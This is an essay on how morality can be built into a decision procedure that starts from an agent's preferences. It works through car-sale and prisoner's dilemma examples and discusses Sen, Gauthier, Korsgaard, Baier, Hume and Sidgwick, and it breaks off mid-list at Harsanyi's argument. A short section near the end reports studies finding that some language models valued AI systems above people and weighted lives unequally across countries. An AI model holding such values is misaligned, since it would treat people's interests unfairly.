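# From personal preferences to moral decisions: how morality can be built into an individual's decision procedure

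## Why a rational choice can be morally wrong

Economists and decision theorists usually call a choice rational when it follows from the chooser's own preferences and those preferences are consistent. Moral philosophers ask whether the choice was right, given what it did to other people and how it treated them. A choice can therefore be rational but morally wrong. A swindler who knows what she wants, ranks her options consistently and takes the one at the top is rational by the decision theorist's standard, even though she wrongs the people she cheats.

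Moral philosophers have long asked how to get from an agent's own preferences to moral choices. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen stated the problem more formally in the 1970s, and researchers in artificial intelligence took it up later, when they began to build systems that choose on people's behalf. Some writers hope that clear-sighted self-interest is enough to produce moral choices. Others use moral rules to exclude options, give moral considerations a weight, or rank the agent's preferences themselves. All these approaches start from an agent's preferences over a set of options, and much depends on what one takes those preferences to be.

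### Two examples

A seller has a car with a fault that the buyer cannot see. With the fault, the car is worth 3,500 to him. If she conceals the fault, he pays 5,000 and loses 1,500. If she discloses it, they settle on 3,000 and he gains 500. She can also sell the car as scrap for 1,000, and the buyer then neither gains nor loses.

| Option | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Conceal the fault | 5,000 | −1,500 |
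| Disclose the fault | 3,000 | 500 |
| Scrap the car | 1,000 | 0 |

Concealing and disclosing produce the same total, 3,500. Concealment destroys nothing; it moves 2,000 from the buyer to the seller.

The other example is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The two players choose at the same time. Each cell of the table lists the payoff of the player who picks the row, followed by the other player's payoff.

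| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Defect | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever the other player does, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 3. A player who cares only about her own payoff therefore defects, and two such players get 1 each when they could have had 3 each. The payoffs measure only each player's own advantage, so a player who cares how the other fares does not rank the outcomes by these numbers.

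### What consistency requires

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines preferences as subjective comparative evaluations, of the form "this agent prefers X to Y". Write X ≽ Y when the agent finds X at least as good as Y. She strictly prefers X, written X ≻ Y, when X ≽ Y holds and Y ≽ X does not, and she is indifferent when both hold. A preference ordering is one agent's ranking of the available options. Economists commonly ask two things of it:

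- Completeness: for any two options, X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X, or both.
- Transitivity: if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z.

An agent is rational in the thin sense if her preferences are consistent and she chooses the option she most prefers. This sense is thin because it places no restrictions on what she wants or why.

A utility function assigns each option a number, with higher numbers for more preferred options: u(X) > u(Y) exactly when X ≻ Y. A short list of options can simply be numbered from the bottom up. If a seller prefers concealing to disclosing and disclosing to scrapping, the utilities can be 3, 2 and 1, or equally well 900, 7 and −40, since only the order matters. Making the gaps between the numbers meaningful too requires more information, which the standard method gets from the agent's preferences between lotteries. Economists once used "utility" to mean a quantity of pleasure, but the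 modern term does not imply pleasure, so a nurse who gives away half her salary may also be maximizing her utility function.

The best-known argument that reason requires transitive preferences is the money pump. A stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and she will pay 10 cents for any swap that gets her a stamp she likes better. She walks into a shop with A. The dealer offers her C for A and 10 cents, then B for C and another 10, then A for B and another 10. She now has the stamp she came in with and is 30 cents poorer, and the dealer can start again. The argument has critics, and it works only if each swap stays worth some money to her no matter how much she has already paid. The philosopher Donald Davidson argued for transitivity differently, by comparing "preferred to" with "longer than". He held that someone who denies that length is transitive no longer understands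 what length means.

Both arguments concern only the agent. The money pump harms the collector. No dealer can use it against a seller who ranks concealing first, disclosing second and scrapping third, whatever happens to her buyer.

The conditions exclude a seller whose preferences are inconsistent, but not one who is dishonest. Three options make three pairs, so without ties there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways to answer the three comparisons. Transitivity rules out the two that form cycles. The remaining six are all rational in the thin sense, and of these, two rank concealment first, two rank it second and two rank it last.

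Even someone who behaves well can violate formal consistency conditions. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a dinner guest called Erna declines the only apple in the basket because it would be rude to take the last piece of fruit. Had there been an orange as well, she would have taken the apple. Her choice changes when an option she would not have picked is removed, which violates a standard consistency condition on choices. The natural repair is to describe the options more finely, so that "an apple" and "the last apple" count as different things. This restores consistency, but the politeness comes from the description of the options rather than from the formal condition.

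Completeness is easier to give up than transitivity. Someone may be unable to say, even after further thought, whether she would prefer the death of two acquaintances or the death of one friend. When an ordering has gaps like this, there may be no option that is at least as good as every other, so the rule for choosing can only require an option that no other is better than. A moral ranking, which orders options by how right or wrong they are, may well have such gaps too.

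### Rossi's question

Francesca Rossi, then at IBM Research, applied this point to building decision systems in *Moral Preferences*, the slides of a talk she gave in Berkeley on 27 May 2016. She spoke on the opening day of a programme run by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI safety, and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, according to MIRI's *Colloquium Series on Robust and Beneficial AI (CSRBAI)*. Rossi went through the standard tools for representing preferences and the properties that researchers want from them. For an individual, rationality meant a transitive ordering. The list for groups was longer and included fairness and resistance to strategic voting, but it didn't mention morality either. She concluded that "Rationality does not imply morality" and asked how to embed morality in a decision process so that it generates moral decisions.

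In her abstract for a workshop in New York the same year, published in the University of Oxford's *Abstracts, Ethics for AI Workshop, IJCAI-16, New York*, she asks how humans, as well as machines, can move from individuals' personal preferences to moral behaviour. The slides use examples about machines, such as a butler robot that should make dinner but should not cook the cat when the fridge is empty. The robot ranks dinner above no dinner, and that ordering contains no inconsistency to correct.

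As a starting point, Rossi noted that ethical theories and preferences both set priorities over actions. She described an ethical theory as a function that takes a context and returns a partial order over actions, partial because some actions may be incomparable. If that is right, the formal tools that computer scientists built for preferences might also work for ethics, and the task becomes merging the two orderings. In one approach she sketched, the moral order takes priority and preferences decide only where they are consistent with it. Citing a 1974 paper by Sen, she also raised the idea of a meta-ranking, which ranks whole preference orderings by how moral they are. She presented all this as research questions and said in the abstract that she had no answers to them.

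According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "better than" seems to have the same structural properties whether it expresses somebody's wishes or an impersonal judgment of value. But an agent can have different reasons to follow two rankings that share a structure. A moral ranking of the seller's three options looks like a preference ordering on paper, but that doesn't mean it records what she or anyone else happens to want.

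### What morality is supposed to add

Most moral theories include some kind of impartiality. The self-interested seller treats the 2,000 she gains by concealing as decisive and the 2,000 the buyer loses as nothing, but from an impartial standpoint it cannot matter that the money goes to her in particular. Whether impartiality favors disclosure depends on the kind. Someone who simply adds up the gains has no reason to prefer honesty, because the total is 3,500 either way. Someone who gives priority to the person who ends up worst off will want disclosure, because it leaves the buyer with 500 instead of −1,500.

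Most people would hold that the seller may not deceive the buyer for profit, whatever the totals are. A rule of this sort, called a moral constraint, excludes an option however much the agent prefers it. Suppose that concealment brought the seller 6,000 and still cost the buyer 1,500. The total would then favour the fraud, 4,500 against 3,500, but the constraint would still rule it out. In Rossi's textbook account of the underlying disagreement, consequentialists judge actions by the good and bad in their consequences, while deontologists hold that actions are good or bad in advance.

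The seller can also be given two kinds of reason to tell the buyer about the fault. "Tell him, or he will sue you" gives her a reason only as long as she minds being sued, so it lapses if she is emigrating tomorrow. "Tell him, because he is relying on your word" is meant to hold whatever she wants. Immanuel Kant called such demands categorical, and philosophers still dispute whether there are any. A sceptic can reply that the words only express what other people want of the seller. But a morality without reasons of this kind would not bind the very people whose preferences lead them to act wrongly.

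In the game, unlike in the car sale, an impartial observer and the two self-interested players agree that 3 each is better than 1 each. They disagree about what a single player should do, given that she controls only her own move. The observer recommends cooperation because the player would lose 1 and the other would gain 3, while the player considers only her own loss. It is also less clear than in the car sale that morality demands this sacrifice, at least from a player who expects the other to defect and leave her with 0.

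### Which preferences one starts from

Writers use the phrase "the agent's preferences" to mean several things. It can mean her expected advantage, which is how well she thinks she would do under each option. It can mean what she chooses or would choose, which is how the economist Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to define preference, without referring to mental states. Or it can mean her overall judgment of the options, taking into account her own interest, her friends, her principles and whatever else she cares about.

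A seller might disclose the fault even though she expects to gain more by concealing it and is sure that nobody would ever catch her. An economist who treats her choices as a measure of her advantage has to conclude that she is better off with 3,000 than with 5,000, which may be false. People's choices depend on more than their own welfare, so, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, one cannot tie preferences strongly to both welfare and choice.

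In *Rational Fools*, Sen (1977) attacked economic theory chiefly for its principle, stated by the nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth, that every agent acts only from self-interest. Peter and Schmid (2005), in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment*, trace his argument to a distinction between three motives: narrow self-interest, sympathy and commitment. *Amartya Sen’s commitments* (2012), an essay on Sen's paper, includes the key passages. Your concern is sympathy if knowing that others are tortured makes you sick, and commitment if it doesn't make you feel worse off but you think the torture is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it.

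In the car example, the seller gains 5,000 from concealment and 3,000 from disclosure. A sympathetic seller would lose sleep over the buyer's loss, and avoiding that is worth 2,500 to her. Concealment is then worth only 5,000 − 2,500 = 2,500 to her, so she discloses, for a reason that can easily be explained by ordinary economics. A committed seller would feel no such distress. Concealment is still worth the full 5,000 to her, but she gives up 2,000 by disclosing because she thinks it wrong to cheat the buyer. Commitment, in Sen's words, "drives a wedge between personal choice and personal welfare".

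The committed seller may feel pleased with herself afterwards. Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, concludes that sympathy and commitment differ in the reason that moves the person, not in the welfare she expects. On that reading, the seller's pleasure does not make her less committed, provided she did not disclose in order to get it. It also makes the distinction hard to see from outside, because both sellers do the same thing. Sen accepted this, and held that evidence of commitment has to come from sources such as introspection and discussion as well as from observed choices.

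But commitment is not enough to make an action moral. A gang member who goes to prison rather than inform on his friends acts for a reason other than his own expected advantage, and the reason may be a bad one. Commitment shows that people can act against their own advantage without being confused, but it does not show that their cause is good.

Sen objected that the standard theory uses one ordering to represent a person's interests, welfare, choices and judgments all at once. Someone with no use for the distinctions between these might be consistent, he wrote, but "must be a bit of a fool". The economist John Harsanyi had already given each person two orderings, one of subjective preferences and one of ethical preferences. Sen thought this an advance, but it provides no way to decide when the two conflict, which is the main difficulty. If the seller's subjective ordering ranks concealment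 first and her ethical ordering ranks disclosure first, she understands her preferences better but still has no way to choose between them.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman disagrees with Sen about the word "preference". He argued in 2012 that in economics it always refers to total preferences, the agent's ranking with everything taken into account, including her commitments. On this view, the honest seller prefers to disclose, partly because she thinks cheating is wrong, so she does not choose against her preferences. The objection has force because it keeps the link between what people prefer and what they do, which is most of what economists want from the concept. It also removes the need to explain how an agent could intentionally do what, all things considered, she would rather not do. Hausman is not committed to the view that Sen was attacking, because total preferences plainly do not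 measure a person's welfare.

But on Hausman's usage the difficulty arises earlier, when the agent forms her total ranking out of partial ones. Suppose the seller compares her options by her own gain, the buyer's gain, and how quickly she can be rid of the car. By her own gain, the order is conceal, disclose, scrap. By the buyer's gain, it is disclose, scrap, conceal. The scrapyard will take the car today, an apparently sound car sells within the week, and one disclosed as faulty takes a month, so by speed the order is scrap, conceal, disclose. Each of these orderings is complete and transitive. Yet if she goes by the majority of respects, concealing beats disclosing, disclosing beats scrapping, and scrapping beats concealing, which is a cycle. Numerical weights would avoid the cycle, but somebody has to supply them. The problem also extends beyond majority counting. According to the Stanford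 Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ian Steedman and Ulrich Krause proved in 1986 that no rule for deriving total from partial preferences meets four plausible-looking conditions and always yields a complete and transitive result.

The dispute matters in practice because anyone who builds morality into a decision procedure risks counting it twice. Suppose a seller would never conceal a fault, and also has a moral scruple about putting a faulty car back on the road, even with the buyer's full knowledge. She weighs the scruple at 1,500. Disclosing is then worth 3,000 − 1,500 = 1,500 to her and scrapping 1,000, so she prefers to sell the car honestly. A designer asks for her preferences and mistakes these figures for her personal preferences. He then adds morality by subtracting another 1,500 for the faulty car on the road. Disclosure falls to 0, and his procedure recommends scrapping the car. Before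 counting the scruple, this leaves the seller 2,000 and the buyer 500 worse off than an honest sale, though both the seller and the designer valued the scruple at only 1,500.

The designer's plan makes little sense if "preferences" means total preferences, as it does for Hausman, because these already contain whatever moral concern the agent has. One can only ask whether she gave that concern enough weight. Adding morality requires a narrower starting point, and the convenient one is the agent's ordering before moral considerations come in, whether or not that ordering is selfish. These personal preferences include sympathy but not moral commitments, which enter at a later step. The line is not always easy to draw in practice. Philosophers who want to filter people's preferences before using them to judge welfare face a similar problem, because it is contentious which preferences to keep,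 and the result looks paternalistic if someone else decides.

The first step is to check whether personal preferences in this sense need to be supplemented at all. They would not if far-sighted self-interest already led the seller to disclose and the players to cooperate, as David Gauthier claimed it would for the cooperative agents he called constrained maximizers. If they do, the next step is to obtain a moral ranking of the options, including its gaps. That ranking then has to be combined with the preferences by a definite rule, which Harsanyi's pair of orderings lacked. The last step is to test whether the resulting choices are moral. The consistency of the procedure is not evidence that they are, as the seller's case showed.

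## Whether self-interested reasoning leads to morality by itself

People have long hoped that self-interest is enough to make people moral. Plato's *Republic* argues that just people are better off than unjust people. The idea still appeals, partly because it would give even those who care about nobody else a reason to be moral.

The philosopher Kurt Baier opened his book *The Rational and the Moral Order* with the difficulty this hope faces. According to *Kurt Baier on Reason and Morality* (1997), a critical notice of the book, it comes from three claims that each seem true but cannot all be true together:

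- Conduct is rational only if it promotes the agent's own good.
- Moral conduct is rational.
- Morality often requires conduct that does not promote the agent's own good.

Those who think self-interest leads to morality by itself have to deny the last claim. They hold that dishonesty looks profitable to the seller only because she has overlooked the next deal, or how much others can tell about her. Kantians deny that only one's own good makes conduct rational. Followers of David Hume doubt that moral conduct is rational for everyone.

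### When the players meet again

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a player's payoff is 1 higher if she defects than if she cooperates, whatever the other player does. Repeating the game can change that because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* explains, a player can use her current move to reward or punish the other's earlier ones.

Suppose that after every round there is a chance δ of another round with the same partner, and that he plays a grim trigger: he cooperates until she defects, and from then on he always defects. If she always cooperates she gets 3 per round, for an expected total of 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ). If she defects at once she gets 4, but at most 1 in each later round, for a total of 4 + δ/(1 − δ). She does at least as well by cooperating when

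3/(1 − δ) ≥ 4 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 4 − 3δ, so δ must be at least 1/3. Defecting raises her payoff by 1 now and lowers it by 2 in every later round, so she does at least as well by cooperating if she can expect at least half a further round on average.

That is not much to ask, and a good deal of everyday honesty probably depends on it. But the same reasoning supports other ways of playing. If he defects in every round regardless, her best answer is to do the same, so two clear-headed players can stay at 1 each forever. Self-interest can also sustain exploitation. Suppose she cooperates in every round, he cooperates only in every other round, and each threatens to defect for good if the other breaks the pattern. She averages 1.5 per round and he averages 3.5. Her 1.5 is still better than the 1 she would get from mutual defection, and neither can gain by breaking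 the pattern once δ is above roughly 0.77.

Cooperation also requires that the players not know which round is the last. If they do know, both defect in that round, because no punishment can follow. In the round before, the threat of punishment is empty, since both will defect in the last round anyway, so they defect there too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first.

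Reputation allows people outside the deal to punish fraud too. Suppose a discovered fraud would cost the car seller 10,000 in lost trade. Concealment brings her 2,000 more than an honest sale, so it still pays whenever the chance of discovery is below one in five. The chance may be well below that if the fault shows up years later and looks like ordinary wear. A private seller with only one car to sell has no trade to lose. Some victims could never punish anyone, even if they knew who had wronged them, because they are too young, ill or poor to be worth dealing with again.

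### Consistent players in the laboratory

A repeated game rewards a certain discipline, so consistent people might cooperate more for that reason alone. Moghaddasi Kelishomi, Sgroi and Sofianos tested this with 256 participants in October 2025 (*Rationality and Cooperation*, University of Warwick working paper, 2026).

The study first measured how consistent each participant's choices were. Participants made 25 choices about how to divide points between two accounts, knowing that the computer would pay out one of the two at random. Consistency was scored from 0 to 1, where 1 means that some utility function could account for all 25 choices, and a lower score reflects, roughly, how much money the person wasted through inconsistency. The test is a little stricter than rationality in the thin sense, because it also penalizes anyone who puts more points in the account where points are more expensive,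 when both accounts are equally likely to pay.

The experimenters then sorted the participants into four groups by score and had them play repeated prisoner's dilemmas within their own group, without telling them the basis for the grouping. In each round, both players earned 48 units if they both cooperated and 25 if they both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 50 and the other player 12. The chance of another round was 0.75, and everyone played 30 matches, 98 rounds in all. By the calculation above, a player who defects against a grim trigger gains 2 units at first and then loses 23 in each later round, so cooperation needs only a 0.08 chance of another round to be worthwhile.

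In the first round, consistency made no detectable difference. By the later matches, the most consistent quarter of players cooperated almost 80% of the time and everyone else about 50%. Over the whole session, the top group's cooperation rate was 21 percentage points higher, and they earned about 5 units more per round.

Moghaddasi Kelishomi and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to slips, moves that were the opposite of what a participant's estimated strategy prescribed. In the second half of the session, slips made up 2.4% of moves in the top group and 8.5% in the others. The difference matters because a single slip can end cooperation. Two grim-trigger players who slip at the higher rate have about a 49% chance of getting through four rounds, the expected length of a match, without a slip, compared with 82% at the lower rate.

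The paper contrasts these slips with failures to keep track of where one is in a strategy, which it attributes to lower intelligence. The two kinds of error are less separate than the conclusion suggests, since in the second half the top group also made fewer tracking errors (1.8% against 3.8%). Because each consistent player had consistent partners, the results also cannot show what such a player would do among careless ones.

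The most important point for the question of morality, though, is that cooperation was the profitable plan. The consistent players became better at carrying out that plan, but they had not started out kinder. A seller with the same discipline would hide her faults without ever revealing them by accident.

### Gauthier's constrained maximizers

Repetition cannot encourage cooperation in a game that two strangers play only once. Gauthier (1986), in *Morals by agreement*, tried to show that self-interested people have reason to cooperate even there. He was answering the Foole, a character in Hobbes's *Leviathan* who sees why people make agreements but not why he should keep one when breaking it would benefit him. Baier (1988), in *Rationality, Value, and Preference*, describes Gauthier as starting with a presumption against morality and accepting only duties that each individual endorses through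 their own reasoning.

Gauthier compared two dispositions. A straightforward maximizer always does what brings her the most utility. A constrained maximizer gives up some utility to reach a fair outcome that is good for everyone, provided she expects the others to do their part. If she expects them to defect, she defects too.

Gauthier based fairness on an imagined bargain. He measured each person's concession as a share of the most she could have gained, and chose the outcome that makes the largest concession as small as possible. In the prisoner's dilemma, the players start from 1 each. If they may use lotteries, the most either could claim while leaving the other no worse off than at the start is 3.67, a gain of 2.67. Mutual cooperation gives each a gain of 2, so each concedes a quarter of that possible gain, and no other outcome has a smaller largest concession.

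Sugden, in *On David Gauthier’s Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, rejects the criticism that Gauthier contradicts himself because the payoffs already record what the players want and defecting always yields more of it. He reads the payoffs as a measure of what each player would choose if no other rational agent were involved. This leaves open how a rational person should choose when someone else is choosing too.

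The argument depends on people being able to see what kind of person they are dealing with. Gauthier called people translucent if others can judge their dispositions correctly more often than by guessing, but not always. Koons (1994) points out in *Gauthier and the Rationality of Justice* that someone who really is a constrained maximizer is then more likely to be taken for one than someone who only pretends to be.

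Let r be the share of constrained maximizers in the population. When two of them meet, they recognize each other and cooperate with probability p, and otherwise both defect. When one meets a straightforward maximizer, she mistakes him for one of her own kind with probability q, cooperates, and gets 0 while he gets 4. Otherwise both defect and get 1. The expected payoffs are:

- Constrained maximizer: r[3p + (1 − p)] + (1 − r)(1 − q) = 1 + 2rp − (1 − r)q
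- Straightforward maximizer: r[4q + (1 − q)] + (1 − r) = 1 + 3rq

The constrained maximizer does better when 2rp > 3rq + (1 − r)q. Dividing by 2rq gives

p/q > 1.5 + 0.5(1 − r)/r.

The ratio p/q measures how well people tell cooperators from cheats. The 1.5 comes from what cheats gain by fooling cooperators, and the remaining term comes from what cooperators lose to cheats. The remaining term grows quickly as cooperators become rare.

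| Share of constrained maximizers (r) | p/q must exceed |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.56 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.3 | 2.67 |
| 0.1 | 6 |
| 0.01 | 51 |

Suppose constrained maximizers recognize each other 80% of the time and straightforward maximizers fool them 30% of the time. The ratio of these rates is 2.67, so constraint has the higher expected payoff if more than 30% of the population practice it. In an evenly split population, a constrained maximizer expects 1.65 and a straightforward one 1.45. If only one person in ten is constrained, the figures are 0.89 and 1.09, and she would do better by defecting on everyone. If dispositions with higher payoffs spread, constrained maximizers would take over from a starting share of 50% but die out from one of 10%.

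Gauthier accepted this dependence and wrote that "In a world of Fooles it would not pay to be a constrained maximizer". He thought that real people can read one another well enough, and that enough of them are reasonably just. Sugden finds the argument somewhat strained here, because it makes a theory about perfectly rational actors depend on informal guesses about real ones.

Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, refined the model by including accidental exploitation, where one cooperator recognizes the other but is not recognized in return. He still found the argument defective, because he thought it works only for a single person entering a population of people who follow fixed rules. If the others are choosing their dispositions too, the newcomer cannot treat r as given.

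The car seller can do a similar calculation. Suppose that a buyer who detects her dishonesty walks away, and she gets only 1,000 from the scrapyard. If this happens with probability t, she earns 5,000 − 4,000t on average by being dishonest and 3,000 by being honest. Honesty earns her more if buyers detect dishonesty more than half the time. That may hold in a village, but it is much less likely on a website where buyers know the seller only by a username and a few photographs.

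### Why keep the disposition when the moment comes

Even if the numbers are favorable, they show only that people benefit from being constrained maximizers, and it still has to be shown that acting as one is rational. Darwall (2022) describes Gauthier's argument for this further step. People will often do better if they accept a theory that requires them to keep their agreements, because otherwise nobody will make agreements with them. Gauthier concluded that the theory it is rational to accept is also the correct theory of rational conduct.

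The step is open to doubt, because accepting a false theory can be useful. Derek Parfit gives an example in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A robber threatens to hurt a man's children unless he opens the safe. The man takes a drug that makes him crazy for a while, so that threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug is rational, but it doesn't follow that his behavior under its influence is rational.

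MacIntosh (1989), in *Two Gauthiers?*, develops the point with a version of the game in which one player moves second. The other player has already cooperated, persuaded by her disposition to cooperate. She now gets 3 if she cooperates and 4 if she defects, so the same reasoning that led her to acquire the disposition is now a reason to get rid of it. Gauthier can reply that a disposition she would drop now would never have persuaded anyone, so she needs one that lasts. MacIntosh grants this, but thinks it shows only that the second player had good reason to want to be bound. She still has every reason to want to escape once the other player has moved.

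MacIntosh finds two accounts of this disposition in Gauthier's book, and neither gives Gauthier everything he wanted. The disposition might be a mechanism, such as a strong habit, that makes her cooperate whatever she prefers at the time. She has then arranged for herself to act irrationally, and her cooperation is not voluntary in the ordinary sense. It might instead be a new preference for cooperating with people who share that preference. In the game, this preference would have to be worth more than 1 to her, so that 3 plus its value exceeds 4. She then cooperates willingly and rationally, but she is no longer constraining herself, because she now wants to cooperate more than anything else.

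MacIntosh prefers the second reading. It makes good psychological sense, and Gauthier expected upbringing to teach people to feel guilty about cheating, though he did not want his argument to depend on this. But on this reading, self-interest produces moral conduct only by giving the agent a reason to add to her preferences. Her original preferences never favor cooperating in the game.

Gauthier answered by changing the standard of rationality. On his account, an action is rational if it comes from the best disposition to have, even when another action would benefit the agent more. He insisted that this is not ordinary maximization "in its most effective disguise". His answer is consistent, but a straightforward maximizer can ask why she should judge actions by the disposition they come from when doing so leaves her with less. In 2013 Gauthier replaced constrained maximization with Pareto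 optimization, which aims at outcomes where nobody can gain without someone else losing. This is a reasonable aim for a group, but it is less clear that it follows from what each member wants separately.

### People with nothing to offer

Even if Gauthier is right about agreements, his theory protects only people whose cooperation benefits others. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player can give the other 3 by giving up 1 herself. Suppose one player is too weak to give anything. The other could still give him 3 by giving up 1, but she would get nothing in return, so she has no self-interested reason to make an agreement with him. The theory also gives her no reason not to harm him if she would gain from it. Most people would say his weakness makes harming him worse.

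Gauthier had a partial reply. He held that people must not enter the bargain with advantages they gained by making others worse off than they would have been with no interaction. This condition, which he adapted from John Locke, rules out beating a weaker person and then offering to stop in return for that person's labor. But it applies only to people who intend to cooperate, and it is hard to see why a strong person would accept it out of self-interest, since he might do better by refusing.

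Gauthier accepted that a morality based on mutual benefit excludes those who have nothing to offer. He wrote that animals, the unborn and people born with severe disabilities fall outside it. But he hoped that people who live in fair cooperation would come to care about one another for their own sake. Some of this affection might well reach the weak, in which case affection, rather than the bargain, would protect them.

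This objection seems more serious than the one about keeping the disposition, because even someone who accepts everything Gauthier said about rational choice still has a morality that omits some of the people who need it most. Better lie detectors would not fix that, since they would only make it easier to recognize good partners.

### Whether immorality is a failure of reason

Some philosophers argue that the seller who conceals the fault may be entirely right that doing so benefits her and still be reasoning badly, because good reasoning takes account of more than one's own advantage.

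Christine Korsgaard argued for this in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996). Her argument, in outline, has four steps:

1. People can step back from a desire and ask whether it gives them a reason to act.
2. They answer by appeal to a practical identity, a description under which they value themselves, such as being a parent or a doctor.
3. A person can give up most of these identities, but she needs some identity in order to have reasons at all, because she is a reflective human being. If she values anything, she must therefore value her own humanity.
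4. Reasons are not private. Whatever makes her humanity valuable makes everyone else's valuable too.

If the argument works, the seller cannot consistently treat her own purposes as worth pursuing while treating the buyer as a mere means to them. Pauer-Studer writes in *Identity, Commitment, and Morality* (2006) that Korsgaard makes a universalization principle part of being a rational agent. An immoral person would then violate a standard that she already accepts just by deliberating.

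The argument depends mostly on its last step, which is also the easiest to resist. The seller can agree that her purposes matter to her and that the buyer's purposes matter to him without conceding that his matter to her. G. A. Cohen, responding to Korsgaard in the same volume, raised a related problem with the idea of practical identity. He imagined a Mafioso who lives by a code of strength and honor. The man reflects, values himself under a description, and would feel that he had betrayed himself if he let an enemy go. Korsgaard replied that deeper reflection would lead him to give up this identity, but this reply depends on the same last step.

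Baier started instead from society, arguing in *The Moral Point of View* (1958) that a world in which everyone puts self-interest first is worse for everyone than one in which moral rules override it. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 1 if both put self-interest first and 3 if both follow the moral rules. He concluded that reason should rank moral considerations above self-interested ones. According to *The Rational Knave* (1988), Baier held that even a clever, prudent and self-controlled immoral person must fall short of full rationality in some way, but he did not hold that every immoral person is irrational.

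Baier's argument gives every player a reason to want moral rules in force, but less clearly a reason to obey them. If the others already obey, a player gets 4 by defecting, and the rules stay in force without her. Baier can answer that a principle nobody would want everyone to follow cannot be a principle of reason. But this test requires her to choose by what would happen if everyone chose alike, and a purely self-interested player has not accepted it.

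A puzzle that Baier himself raised also counts somewhat against his view. People generally think that a society should punish immorality but not irrationality. If the dishonest seller's fault were one of reasoning, she would be like someone who puts her savings into a hopeless business, and others would pity or advise her. Instead, they blame her for what she did to the buyer.

Followers of Hume conclude that morality doesn't originate in reason. For Hume, people can use reason to learn what is true and how to get what they want, but not to determine what to want. He wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger. Baier objected that people often call emotions such as fear and anger irrational. A Humean can agree that fear of a harmless spider is irrational, because it depends on a false belief about spiders. But the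 dishonest seller has no false beliefs about the car or the buyer, so a Humean can't call him irrational on these grounds.

In his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*, Hume described a sensible knave, who is honest as a general rule but cheats when it is to his advantage. Hume admitted that if such a person feels no reluctance to cheat, it will be hard to convince him by argument. That doesn't make the knave's conduct any better, and the rest of society can still condemn him and bring up its children to feel the reluctance he lacks.

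Pauer-Studer places Sen between Kant and Hume. Sen thought that rational people examine their goals critically and that moral considerations can count in this examination, so reason is not limited to finding means. But he did not equate the rules of rationality with the rules of morality. Baier, who debated the relation between the two with Sen in 1977, gave an example that fits this more modest view. Jill would rather dance with Jack, but she sits out the dance because her mother has forbidden it. Baier argued that if this is a good enough reason, Jill is not irrational to act against her preference. The example allows for moral reasons but does not prove that everyone has them.

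In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), Henry Sidgwick found it reasonable for a person to give special importance to her own happiness, since it is her life and nobody else's. He found it equally reasonable to hold that her happiness matters no more than anyone else's from the point of view of the universe, and he could not show that either principle was mistaken. Following either one would always lead to the same action if some power ensured that acting morally was always in a person's own interest, but he did not think ethics alone could establish that such a power exists. Without one, he thought, practical reason supports two principles that can conflict.

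On Sidgwick's view, the dishonest seller has a self-interested reason to be dishonest, worth 2,000 to her, and a reason of duty not to be, and no further principle determines which should prevail. This describes her situation better than views that deny that one of the two reasons exists. It is a problem for anyone who hopes to derive morality from clear thinking, but less of a problem for someone designing a decision procedure, who does not have to prove that selfishness is irrational.

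### Consistent preferences in language models

Researchers can examine consistency and morality separately in language models. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues repeatedly asked models which of two outcomes they preferred, then checked how well a single utility function could account for the answers. Among the models available in early 2025, the fit improved with scale, so the larger models came closer to the economist's picture of a rational agent.

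The fitted utilities were not correspondingly more moral. In some cases the models valued AI systems more than people, and they gave unequal weight to lives in different countries. Correcting inconsistencies would not have removed either result.

Later work gives some reason to doubt that these were settled preferences. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested the stability of the values that surveys find in leading models, and found that the answers changed a great deal with the format of the question. *Utility Engineering* required models to choose between two outcomes, so a model could show that it valued two lives equally only by splitting its answers evenly, and a slight tilt caused by the wording would look like a preference. If the answers depend on the format, the unequal weights may partly be artifacts, and the models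 are less consistent than a good fit within one format suggests.

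## Obtaining a moral ranking of the options

Since self-interest does not reliably lead to moral choices, a decision procedure needs another source for its moral ranking. A designer can derive the ranking from the preferences of everyone affected, write it down as rules, or learn it from people's judgments. A designer who cannot decide which moral theory is right can also try to combine several.

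### Harsanyi's impartial observer

Harsanyi gave each person two orderings. The ethical ordering records her moral preferences, which she forms by considering everyone's interests equally. According to Heath (1988), Harsanyi held that value judgments about social welfare must rest on these moral preferences. To find them, a person imagines that she has an equal chance of being anyone the decision affects.

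This requires a utility scale on which the gaps mean something, and Harsanyi took his from expected utility theory. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain the scale with fruit. Suppose someone likes bananas best and coconuts least, and give these utilities of 1 and 0. If she is indifferent between a strawberry and a lottery with a 70% chance of a banana and a 30% chance of a coconut, then a strawberry has a utility of 0.7. A lottery's expected utility is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by its probability. She always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility if her preferences are complete and transitive and meet two further conditions:

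- Independence: if she prefers one lottery to another, she still does when both include the same chance of some third outcome.
- Continuity: no outcome is so good or so bad that a small enough chance of it cannot be offset.

Harsanyi's argument then takes four steps:

1. The observer's preferences meet these conditions, so she ranks lotteries by expected utility.
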